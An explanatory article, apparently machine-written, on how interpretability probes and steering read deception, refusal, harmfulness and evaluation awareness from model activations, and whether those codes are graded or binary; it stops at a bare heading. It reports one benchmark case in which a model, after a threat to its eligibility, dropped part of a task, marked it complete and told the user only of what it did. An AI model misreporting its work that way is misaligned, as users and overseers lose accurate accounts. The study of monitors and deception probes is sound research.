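# Graded and binary readings of safety concepts inside language models

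## How safety concepts are read from a model's activations

As a language model processes text, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Some safety researchers examine these for things the output may not show, such as whether the model represents a request as harmful, is about to refuse, is giving a deceptive answer, or represents the conversation as a test. The usual method reduces each concept to a single number. Researchers then compare that number with a cut-off, or change it and observe what the model does.

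The number read from a model's activations varies continuously, but people usually draw a yes-or-no conclusion from it, such as "the model was deceptive here." Whether the concept inside the model is itself an amount (the graded reading) or one of two states (the binary reading) is a separate question, and most of the tools can be used without answering it.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through layers, which are computing steps that run one after another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B has 80. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called its activation. The activation depends on the earlier text as well as the token, so the activation at the last word of a question can carry information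 about the whole question.

Activations are lists of raw numbers, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call "opaque to a human reader" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It helps to treat each list as a point in space. A list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where distances and angles work the same way. Most of the methods below rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) build on this hypothesis in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, but they also list exceptions, including features that need more than one dimension.

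### Finding a direction

To find the direction for a concept, researchers write contrastive pairs, which are matched examples with and without the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception with 306 true statements. They gave each statement to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once under an instruction calling the model an honest assistant and once under one calling it deceptive. The assistant's reply was the same both times, and they cut off its last five words so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They recorded activations only on the words of the reply, because a classifier could have picked up the words "honest" and "deceptive" in the instruction without detecting deception.

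The researchers averaged the activations for the deceptive and honest versions separately, then took the difference between the two averages. Whatever both versions in a pair share, such as Pluto, the grammar and the topic, cancels out, and the remainder is the direction.

Other groups use the same method for other concepts. For awareness of being tested, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and read the activation at the last token. For refusal, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared average activations over 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 ordinary ones. Because these prompts are not matched in pairs, the resulting direction can also reflect differences in topic between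 the two sets.

Each layer yields its own direction, so researchers have to choose among them. Bajwa and Poesio used layer 12, the earliest layer at which honest and deceptive examples separated best. Nguyen and colleagues had 480 candidate directions, one for each combination of six example sets and 80 layers, and kept the best one from each set.

The wording of the pairs strongly affects the resulting direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) crossed six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use and wrapped identical task text in each combination, which gave 36 directions for evaluation awareness in each of ten open models. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, and is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, while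 two from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. So a direction labeled "evaluation awareness", and any score along it, depends in good part on how the experimenter phrased the prompts. Noël notes that researchers build directions for refusal and truthfulness in the same way.

### The score, with an example in two dimensions

The score is how far an activation lies along the direction. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and a researcher had two contrastive pairs.

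| Example | Activation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, pair 1 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Honest, pair 2 | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Deceptive, pair 1 | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Deceptive, pair 2 | (6, 6) | 8.4 |

The honest average is (2, 1) and the deceptive average is (5, 5). Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives (3, 4), an arrow of length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that points the same way. The score of any activation (x, y) is then 0.6x + 0.8y. This is called a projection, and it gives the position where a perpendicular from the point meets the line through the origin along the arrow. The honest average scores 2 and the deceptive average scores 7. With thousands of dimensions, the sum has thousands of terms, but the operation is the same.

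A new reply with the activation (3.5, 3) scores 2.1 + 2.4 = 4.5, exactly halfway, and the point lies midway between the two averages. But an activation of (7.5, 0) also scores 4.5, and that point is far from all four examples. The two scores match because the score measures only an activation's position along one line.

Scores are easy to misread without knowing what a high score means and how the scores of individual tokens are combined. Heidari and colleagues subtract the test average from the ordinary-use average, so a high score means that the prompt looks like ordinary use. Each token in a reply has its own score. Nguyen and colleagues average these scores, while other groups take the last token's score or the highest one. If half the tokens in a reply score 2 and the other half score 7, the average is 4.5 and the maximum is 7.

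### Probes, thresholds and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label such as deceptive or honest. The simplest probe is the direction just described plus a cut-off. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) includes such a probe among its deception detectors. Logistic regression, another common type, searches for the weights that best separate the two groups of examples. Like the simplest probe, it computes one weighted sum per activation.

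The cut-off is the threshold, the score above which a reading counts as a detection. One way to choose it is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. The researcher runs the probe on harmless cases and places the threshold so that only, say, 1% of them score above it. That share is the false positive rate. (Nguyen and colleagues used another rule, which maximises the share of positives caught plus the share of negatives correctly passed.)

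Many papers describe a probe's quality without choosing a threshold. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In the example above, the AUROC is 1 because both deceptive scores exceed both honest ones. It would still be 1 if the deceptive scores were 2.3 and 2.4. Bajwa and Poesio point out that AUROC measures only the order of the scores.

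A probe that ranks transcripts well can still miss most of the deceptive ones if its threshold is strict. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures that might lead them to misreport what they had done. One of the nine, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged which reports misled the user. The researchers then ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. On transcripts from Gemini models, the probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the 37 deceptive transcripts with the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. The sample is small, and the activations come from GLM reading Gemini's false claims, so the result is only weak evidence about Gemini's own internal state.

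### Steering

A probe can show that activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and look for a change in behaviour. This is called steering, and the multiple is the steering strength. In the two-dimensional example, adding (3, 4) to the first honest activation changes it from (1, 2) to (4, 6) and raises its score from 2.2 to 7.2.

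Bajwa and Poesio scale their directions so that a strength of +1 moves the average honest activation onto the average deceptive one. A strength of +0.5 moves it halfway, to (3.5, 3). Heidari and colleagues scale by the typical length of an activation, and Joad and colleagues chose a strength of 100 for one model and 2.5 for another, so strengths from different papers are not directly comparable. Joad and colleagues also remove a direction by subtracting each activation's component along it, which sets the score to zero.

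### Sparse autoencoder features

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to name the concept in advance, as they do with contrastive pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. For any activation, most features are off, at exactly zero, and the rest are active by some amount. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for, often by looking at the text that activates it.

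Analysts can record whether a feature is active or how strongly it is active. To find features connected with refusal, Joad and colleagues counted a feature as firing whenever its value was above zero, whether it was barely or strongly active. They compared how often each feature fired on harmful prompts that the model refused and on benign prompts that it answered, and kept the ten features with the largest gap.

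### What an audit does with these tools

An audit is an examination of a model meant to support a claim about its safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a large audit. Anthropic trained probes for dishonesty, evaluation awareness and several other concerns, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant. An automated pipeline grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and staff read the most worrying ones, so the probes only had to put transcripts in a useful order.

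Other parts of the audit needed more than a ranking. To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic sampled 300 tokens from the model's own turns in each transcript and took the highest score along each of three directions. One direction came from a single pair of sentences, "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and a version that didn't mention testing. Staff calculated how far each score was from the norm in real coding sessions inside the company, then averaged the three results. They also steered a different version of the model away from representations of being graded, and it then declared less often that it was following the user's instructions. An attempt to measure the same concept with sparse autoencoder features failed.

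Anthropic compared its probes for evaluation awareness with two other methods, one that translates activations into sentences and one that asks the model how likely it is that the transcript was a test. The three methods agreed only weakly. Anthropic suggested that evaluation awareness may have several aspects, or that the measurements may be noisy or flawed.

Audits usually convert graded measurements into counts at some point. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an example from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model rated each audit transcript for internal evaluation awareness from 1 to 10, and Anthropic published the share rated 6 or higher, which was 43%. At 6, the internal evidence begins to connect the awareness to a concrete choice, which is a reason to put the cutoff there. But the published share doesn't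 distinguish a transcript rated 5 from one rated 1, since both fall in the remaining 57%.

Four concepts recur in this work. *Harmfulness* is whether the model represents a request as one that would do harm. *Refusal* is whether it declines to comply. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found separate directions for these two concepts at different tokens. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) can suppress the refusal without removing the representation of harm. The meaning of *deception* varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues mean a report that materially misleads the user, whatever the model intended, while Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs contrast an instruction to deceive with an instruction to be honest. *Evaluation awareness* is whether the model represents its situation as a test rather than real use.

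### A score halfway

In one *AgentDecept* task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a Spotify playlist and remove others. It added the songs, but after a notice threatened its future eligibility, it abandoned the removals, marked the task complete and told the user only about the additions. Suppose a probe scored this report 4.5 on the scale from the example above, halfway between the honest average of 2 and the deceptive average of 7.

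The probe's middling score has three possible explanations. The model may represent deception as a matter of degree, and the report may be partly deceptive because it described the additions truthfully but left out something the user needed. Or the model may have been fully in a deceptive or non-deceptive state, and the probe measured it badly. This would happen if the score was an average over tokens and the probe gave the sentences about the additions a 2 and the claim of completion a 7. It would also happen if the probe's direction came from pairs whose wording fits this kind of task poorly. Finally, the model may have been unsure, perhaps about whether the user would take "complete" to cover the removals. The score would then track something like the probability that the report misleads, rather than how misleading it is.

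An auditor who has only the value 4.5 cannot tell which of these happened. Telling them apart requires more evidence, and the kind of evidence needed may differ for harmfulness, refusal, deception and evaluation awareness.

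## What "graded" and "binary" can mean

Suppose a user who has been drinking asks a chatbot for the quickest route home by car. The user's impairment rises with each drink, while being over the legal limit is a yes-or-no fact. The prompt gives neither the user's weight nor the number of drinks, so the model's confidence that the user is over the limit might be 60%. The reply either contains the route or doesn't. The activations between the prompt and the reply carry some information about all of these, in a form that could be graded or binary.

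So the question of whether a concept is graded or binary has four versions, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

| What may vary | Graded if | Binary if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The property in the world | Cases can have more or less of it | Every case either has it or lacks it |
| The model's confidence that the property holds | It can take any value from 0 to 1 | The model only accepts or rejects the claim |
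| The internal code | Activations take many intermediate values, and these track the amount or the confidence | Activations fall into two groups, and differences within a group carry no information about the concept |
| The behaviour that depends on the code | It changes gradually as the code changes | It switches at some point |

In the driving example, confidence in a binary fact is graded. The danger is also graded, since it grows with each drink, but the reply can still be binary. A model might give the route up to some level of danger and decline above it.

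A plot of a model's refusal rates can look smooth even if each reply is all-or-nothing, because replies to the same prompt vary. For example, a model that fully refuses a request in six attempts out of ten and fully complies in the other four has a refusal rate of 60%.

The internal code is the hardest of the four to observe, and a neural network can produce a graded or a binary one. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, illustrates this with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It turns an input of 0 into 0.50 and an input of 1 into 0.73, so its output is graded near zero. But it turns both 5 and 10 into more than 0.99. A unit that uses this function could receive graded evidence and pass on an almost binary code, with nearly the same output for strong and overwhelming evidence.

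Boleda also reviews evidence that trained networks use near-discrete codes. Bau and colleagues changed the value of a single neuron in a translation model, and the French verb switched from the past tense to the present. This doesn't establish a binary code as the table defines it, since a neuron can control a two-way choice while its own value varies continuously. Most of the evidence also comes from grammar, where options such as "is" and "are" often have no state between them. Boleda describes word meaning as much fuzzier, and harmfulness and deception seem closer to word meaning than to verb tense.

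### Degree, probability and vagueness

A degree is how much of something there is, and a probability is how likely something is. One way to tell them apart is that new information can change the probability without changing the degree. If there is a 60% probability that the user is over the limit, a breath test would move it close to 0 or 100%, but the user would be just as impaired as before.

The breath test might still leave open whether the user is "drunk", because that word is vague. Van Rooij's *Vagueness and linguistics* explains that philosophers' discussions of vagueness centre on tolerance, which means that a vague word is insensitive to small changes in the thing it describes. One more sip never seems to turn a sober person into a drunk one, though enough sips do. "Over the legal limit" isn't tolerant, since one sip can put someone over it.

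Vagueness also differs from ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives "harmful" as an example of both. The word could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even if it is taken to mean only emotional harm, for instance, some cases remain borderline. If half the annotators count reputational harm and half don't, a piece of gossip gets an average label of 0.5, even though every annotator was certain.

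A single number can also combine degree and probability. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, a harm of 4 that is sure to happen and a 50% chance of a harm of 8 both have an expected severity of 4. If annotators rate overall "risk", they may give the two cases the same label, and a probe trained on those labels may give them the same score.

The model's confidence belongs on the probability side. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls it credence, which he defines as subjective probability or degree of belief. The word "degree" is a little misleading here, because a credence of 0.25 that it will rain is a judgment about how likely rain is, not how much will fall.

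Credence also requires a complete claim. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", and that a system can believe a claim, have it as a goal or suppose it for the sake of argument. A high score along a direction may show only that a concept is active. A high score for evaluation awareness, for instance, could reflect a belief that the conversation is a test or just the concept of a test.

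### Where English puts the cut-off

For many probes, someone first decides which training examples count as harmful or deceptive, so the labels reflect the word's cut-off. Linguists have studied where such cut-offs come from. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, treat an adjective such as "expensive" as a measurement that places an object on a scale. A speaker who uses the plain sentence "it was expensive" then compares the object's place on the scale with a standard.

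The standard for a relative adjective, such as "cheap", depends on the comparison. NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission but expensive compared with other things named Pathfinder, such as compasses and mountain bikes. For an absolute adjective, the standard comes from the scale itself. A rod is "bent" if it has any bend at all, and "straight" only if it has none. Other words, such as "extinct", aren't gradable, so it is odd to call one species more extinct than another.

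Two tests can classify many words. If "more X than" sounds normal, the word is gradable. If "completely X" sounds normal, the scale has an end in the direction of X. People say "completely safe" but not "completely dangerous", which suggests that danger has a minimum, no danger at all, but no maximum.

People call a theatre "empty" when a few seats are taken, which might mean that the cut-off for absolute adjectives depends on context. Kennedy and McNally suggest instead treating such sentences as strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose. Similarly, an annotator who labels a slightly inaccurate reply "honest" may be speaking loosely, and wouldn't necessarily defend the label if pressed.

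"Harmful" behaves much like "dangerous". One reply can be more harmful than another, and a reply can be completely harmless, but "completely harmful" sounds odd. Because the scale has a bottom, the cut-off could be fixed just above zero, as with "bent", so that any harm would count. People rarely use the word that strictly. Few would call instructions for sharpening a kitchen knife harmful, even though they carry some risk. What counts as harmful also differs between a children's site and a forum for toxicologists. So harmfulness looks like a graded property whose cut-off changes with the context.

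"Deceptive" is gradable too, and its scale has a bottom because a report can be completely honest. But its usual cut-off seems closer to that bottom. One serious falsehood in a long and otherwise accurate report is enough for many people to call the report deceptive, and a second falsehood makes it more so. A yes-or-no label comes naturally here even though the property has degrees. (Whether lying itself has degrees is partly an empirical question about how people use the word.)

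"Refused" comes from a verb, and Kennedy and McNally find that the scales of such adjectives tend to follow the parts of the event or thing described. "More refused" makes little sense for a single question, but a model that answers five of the ten questions in a request has half refused it. This scale has a bottom and a top, and the degree of refusal is the number of parts refused. It doesn't measure how strongly the model represents refusal on any one question.

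These tests describe how English speakers use a word, and a model may not store the concept the same way. But they show how two research teams who had different contexts in mind when labelling examples could train probes with different cut-offs for "harmful" on the same model.

### True, false or neither

A concept may also have more than two states without being an amount. Truth is a useful test case because researchers can check the labels against a map or a dictionary. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) defines three states with two thresholds. A statement is true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough, and neither otherwise.

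If both thresholds are 0.7, a statement with support of 0.9, whose negation has 0.1, counts as true. If both have 0.5, or both have 0.1, the statement counts as neither true nor false. A probe with one line from false to true in effect assumes that the two supports add up to 1, so it can't separately represent the last case, where there is hardly any evidence either way. The ordinary probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so the last case only makes sense if "support" means something else, such as the amount of relevant evidence.

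The researchers assembled 22,655 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, about half of them negated. For the 6,252 "neither" statements, they invented names based on letter patterns in real ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They discarded names that appeared in reference databases or closely matched a search result. Of 500 candidate city names, 219 remained. They then ran the statements through 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

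They gave ordinary true-or-false probes a way to abstain. They used a separate set of labelled statements to work out which scores support a confident "true" or "false", and counted a statement as "neither" if its score supported both labels or neither. If the probes had measured truth properly, statements about the invented cities should have counted as "neither". In Llama-3-8B, the probe confidently labelled most of them true or false.

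A new probe with separate directions for true, false and neither did substantially better. Its directions for true and false were far from opposite. The pair amounted to 1.93 independent directions out of a maximum of 2, whereas a single line would give a value near 1.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes an earlier result by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, whose truth probes, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. They found that truth occupied a two-dimensional space, with one direction for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. A single score can therefore leave out part of the representation even when every statement is clearly true or false.

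The evidence for a distinct "neither" signal is weaker than for the other two. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered models along the direction for true, the probability of the correct next word changed more than that of a random one. They didn't run this test on the direction for neither, so it is unclear whether the models use that direction. The invented names are also unfamiliar by design, so the probe may partly be detecting unfamiliarity.

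A follow-up, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), suggests that familiarity does matter. It compared statements about invented places with statements about well-known fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." One experiment put 100 such statements before a question about a real fact and counted how often a model stopped accepting true statements it had accepted before. Across 21 models, the unfamiliar statements generally caused more of these reversals than the fictional ones, and models often reversed on more than half of the true statements they had accepted. The "neither" category may therefore cover more than one state.

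### Truth-value gaps

In the invented-city example, the third state comes from missing information, but it can also arise when all the facts are known. If three of five patients improved on a drug and two didn't, neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" is true. Linguists call this a truth-value gap. "All the patients improved", by contrast, is false.

Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, built 1,000 test items from 100 scenarios of this kind and asked seven open models to answer "True", "False" or "Neither". The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On control sentences, such as those with "all" or "not all", they were right at least 95% of the time. But on average they answered "Neither" to both the plain sentence and its negation in only 5% of scenarios, and the best model did so in 15%. The models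 judged the negated sentence false in 84% of cases.

Explaining the rule in the prompt had inconsistent effects. Yi-1.5 improved, from recognising the gap in 1% of scenarios to 56%. Llama-3.1 got worse, and the share of scenarios in which it labelled both sentences false rose from 54% to 99%. When prompted to reason step by step, the models usually reached "False" by restating "the patients" as "all the patients".

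The models answered "Neither" for the plain sentence in 56% of cases when about half of the group had the property, and in 30–34% when only one member had it or only one lacked it. Under the study's labeling rule, the sentence is equally neither true nor false whether one patient in five improved or four in five. The higher rate near the middle is therefore not a measure of how true the sentence is, although a graded reading would also put "half true" there. The study looked only at the models' answers, so it can't show whether their activations contain a third state that the answers don't reflect.

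### How a third state passes for a middle amount

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how the confusion arises inside a model. The point halfway between the honest and deceptive averages, (3.5, 3), had the same score as the distant point (7.5, 0). Suppose the distant point came from a nonsense poem, which asserts nothing and so is neither honest nor deceptive.

A second score, taken at right angles to the first, tells them apart. For an activation (x, y), it is 0.8x − 0.6y.

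| Example | Score along the direction | Score at right angles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest average | 2 | 1 |
| Deceptive average | 7 | 1 |
| Halfway point | 4.5 | 1 |
| Nonsense poem | 4.5 | 6 |

A researcher who records only the first score will read the poem as half deceptive. The contrastive pairs can't prevent this mistake, because they contain only honest and deceptive examples and don't show where anything else lies. The poem could just as easily have scored 2 or 7, much as the invented cities in Llama-3-8B landed among the true and false statements.

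The way software reports a score can also create a false middle. In their token-by-token displays, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad print 0.5 wherever the true-or-false probe's score lies outside its confident regions, so 0.5 there marks an abstention. They also warn that a score of 0.5 from an ordinary probe could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe separates the classes badly. A sigmoid puts the score between 0 and 1, but the score is a probability only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 60% of the statements scored 0.6 are true.

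### What a middling score means under each reading

The playlist report described earlier, which left out the abandoned removals, had a hypothetical score of 4.5. That score alone is consistent with all the readings below, but statistical tests on many such scores can rule out some of them.

| Reading | What a middling score means | In the playlist report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graded property with a graded code | The property is present to a middling amount | The report is partly misleading |
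| Yes-or-no property with graded confidence | The model's confidence is middling | The user will either be misled or not, and the model's confidence is about even |
| Binary code | No middle state exists, and the score comes from averaging or measurement error | Some tokens score near 2 and others near 7 |
| Vague word | The case is borderline, even if the amount is known exactly | Careful annotators disagree about whether this omission counts as "deceptive" |
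| Third state | Neither label applies, and the activation lies off the line between them | The scored tokens are mostly song titles, which assert nothing |
| More than one dimension | The score leaves out part of the representation | False claims and omissions have separate directions, and the probe captures only some of each |
| Graded code with binary behaviour | The activation may be close to the point where behaviour switches | A slightly different prompt would have led the model to mention the removals |

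## How to tell an amount from a two-state code

A single intermediate score is consistent with all of these readings, but experiments on many scores can rule some of them out. Researchers can look at how the scores are distributed, change an input or an activation in small steps, or replace the amount with an on-or-off value and measure what is lost. All three approaches can mislead in fairly predictable ways.

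### Counting the peaks

If a code is binary, scores should form two groups, and any spread within a group should come from noise or from unrelated differences between the texts. A histogram can show whether the scores have two peaks, but the number of peaks can change with the width of the bars, so statisticians often use the dip test instead.

The dip test starts from the cumulative curve, which gives the share of scores below each value. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, while a second peak makes it steepen again. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the data's curve and the closest curve with a one-peak shape. Researchers compare this gap with the dips in random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which is about as close to having two peaks as a one-peak distribution can get. An unusually large dip is evidence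 for more than one peak.

Two states don't always produce two peaks. Suppose half of a model's replies are honest and half deceptive, and the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation, a measure of width. About two-thirds of each group's scores lie within one standard deviation of its centre. The combined curve has two peaks only if the two centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

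This follows from the way a normal curve bends. Near its centre it bends downward, like a dome, and further out it bends upward, like the foot of a hill. The change happens exactly one standard deviation from the centre. At the midpoint between the two centres, one curve falls as fast as the other rises, so the combined curve is level there. If the midpoint is less than one standard deviation from each centre, both curves bend downward and their sum has a single peak. If it is more than one, both bend upward and their sum has a dip in the middle. (In symbols, with centres at −m and m and standard deviation s, the second derivative at the midpoint has the sign of m² − s².)

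In the earlier example, the honest average was 2 and the deceptive average was 7. The table shows what a strictly two-state code would look like at three noise levels.

| Standard deviation of each group | Gap between centres, in standard deviations | AUROC | Shape of the histogram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | above 0.999 | Two separate peaks |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.96 | Two peaks, with the middle only 13% lower |
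| 3 | 1.7 | 0.88 | One peak |

So a probe could have an AUROC as high as 0.92 on a two-state code without a second peak. If one group is rare, a second peak needs an even wider gap, about 3.6 standard deviations when only 5% of the replies are deceptive.

Mixture models can sometimes find two groups under a single peak. A researcher fits one normal curve to the scores and then a mixture of two, and checks which describes the data better. The mixture has five adjustable numbers (two centres, two widths and the share in each group) and the single curve has only two, so the mixture almost always fits more closely. To make the comparison fair, researchers either subtract a penalty for the extra numbers, as the Bayesian information criterion does, or score both models on data left out of the fitting.

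Even then, the comparison shows only whether one or two normal curves fit better. Two often fit better than one when a graded quantity's distribution has a long tail on one side. Real peaks can also come from something other than the concept. If half the examples are computer code and half are prose, a probe for deception might give two peaks because its direction partly separates code from prose.

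### Two peaks from a continuous quantity

A researcher can also create two peaks by leaving out the middle cases. Suppose a model's score equals the harmfulness of a request, from 0 to 10, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a dataset that covers the whole range evenly, about 20% of the scores lie between 4 and 6, and the histogram is one broad plateau. If the researcher keeps only requests rated 0–2 or 8–10, because annotators agree about those, fewer than 0.5% of the scores lie between 4 and 6, and the histogram has two separate peaks. The dip test and the mixture comparison would both correctly find two groups in this dataset, even though the model's code is still graded.

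Contrastive pairs exclude intermediate cases by design, and so do refusal datasets that discard borderline requests. A two-peaked histogram from such examples is therefore almost no evidence for a binary code.

The best remedy is to include middle cases, but another check works without them. In a binary code, differences in score within a group carry no information about the concept. Among the requests rated 0–2 in the trimmed dataset above, harmfulness and score would still have a correlation of 0.5. If the code were binary and the noise unrelated to harmfulness, the correlation would be about zero. The check requires ratings of the amount that don't come from the probe, and the correlation can still mislead if, for example, the more harmful requests are also longer.

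If requests from the whole range still produced two peaks, and the scores within each peak didn't follow the ratings, that would be good evidence for a binary code.

### When every topic has its own threshold

A more careful test is to keep the strength of the input fixed and measure how much the responses vary. Neuroscientists use this test to study global workspace theory, which holds that a sound or image becomes available for report all at once rather than by degrees. For a sound near the limit of hearing, the theory predicts a strong response on some trials, a weak one on others and little in between. Averages over trials or prompts can't reveal this kind of split, and a refusal rate can't show whether each reply is all-or-nothing.

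*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) examined how often the same test would give a wrong result on a language model. In the planned experiment, each text has eight slots and describes an unnamed concept, such as an animal or a vehicle. Between zero and eight slots hold clues about that concept, and the others hold facts about other things. A probe at one layer then scores the text.

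Two kinds of statistical model can describe the scores at each number of clues. The graded kind has one group, whose centre rises as clues are added. The two-state kind has a low group and a high group, and extra clues increase the share of texts in the high group. Van Rooyen fits both kinds to some of the concepts, then calculates the log probability that each gives to the scores for the remaining concepts. The average difference per text measures the evidence for one kind over the other. The difference counts as decisive if its 95% uncertainty interval lies entirely above or below zero.

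The study used simulated scores, so the right answer was known. The statistical models from the original brain study, used unchanged, misclassified 989 of 12,000 graded datasets as two-state. All of these errors came from datasets in which the concepts differed from one another. They were most common where the concepts' thresholds differed most, with 651 errors in 1,000 datasets.

Suppose the score for "horse" rises at around two clues and the score for "tram" rises at around six. At four clues, texts about horses score high and texts about trams score low, even though each concept's score passes through every value in between. The original graded model assumes one threshold for all concepts, so it can't produce a spread of scores that is widest at intermediate numbers of clues. The two-state model can, so it fits the scores better.

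This problem is likely to be worse in language models than in brains. A brain responds differently to the same sound on different trials, but a model with fixed weights computes the same activation each time it processes the same text. All the variation in its activations therefore comes from differences between texts, including their topics.

An improved version of the test let the graded models have different thresholds or spreads for different concepts, or a skewed curve. It mistook none of the 12,000 graded datasets for two-state ones and recognised 599 of 600 two-state datasets. Van Rooyen also ran the dip test and a two-component mixture on the simulated data, and neither matched it on both counts. But the two-state datasets were all easy to recognise, and the improved test's uncertainty intervals were too narrow in half of the graded settings, so it isn't ready for a confirmatory study.

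The improved test can select a graded model even when every concept's score rises very steeply, if the rises happen at different points. For a concept such as harmfulness, it would make sense to plot requests about medicines, weapons and driving separately before pooling them.

### Blending two prompts

Another approach is to move from one example to another in small steps and see whether the model's response changes gradually or jumps. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this with activations in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", and recorded each prompt's activation at the last token after the first layer. Then they reran the first prompt, replacing its activation with a blend of the two. They tested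 50 evenly spaced blends, from entirely the first prompt's activation to entirely the second's, and measured how far each one moved the last layer's activation from its original position.

For dissimilar pairs like this one, the final activation hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. The researchers called the flat parts stable regions. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Each curve is scaled so that the total change equals 1, so a straight line doesn't show how large the change was.

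The researchers then blended 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. The curves were nearly straight in untrained models, which suggests that models learn the jumps. Similar experiments on other model families gave similar results, except on Google's Gemma.

A jump between honest and deceptive activations would show that the later layers respond to the difference in a nearly binary way. It wouldn't show that the activations fall into two groups, because the researcher creates the blends and the model may never produce them from real text. The first prompt above also leads to "quiet" as the next word and the second to "a", so some of the jump may come from the choice between those two words.

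Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, found smoother changes when they altered a model's input. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and asked Llama 3 whether the result was red. As the share of bananas rose, the model's answer shifted smoothly from yes to no. When they asked whether the result was a fruit, the answer stayed yes for every blend.

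In another experiment, Marro and colleagues reduced how much a token counts. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each token adds to the representation of later tokens in proportion to a weight. The researchers multiplied this weight by a number they called the token's duration, normally 1. They gave Llama 3 a sentence with the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they reduced the duration of the four "apple" tokens, the most likely answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities changed smoothly in between. Across 200 counting tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than they would have if duration made no difference.

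The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both comparisons between similar things, apples with bananas and mist with dust, produced gradual change. A transformer's output is a continuous function of its activations, so a small enough step in the activations always produces a small change in the output. A change that looks like a jump with 50 blends may turn out to be a steep slope with 5,000. The steepness of a change therefore means little without a baseline, such as the same blend in an untrained model.

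Marro and colleagues' results also show that a point about halfway between two concepts can represent a third. When they asked for the fruit's most common colour, the answer was red for apples and yellow for bananas, but in Llama 3, Mistral and the first version of Gemma it was green for blends near the middle. An activation midway between honest and deceptive might likewise represent something else, as with the nonsense poem in the earlier example.

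### From 9 to 10

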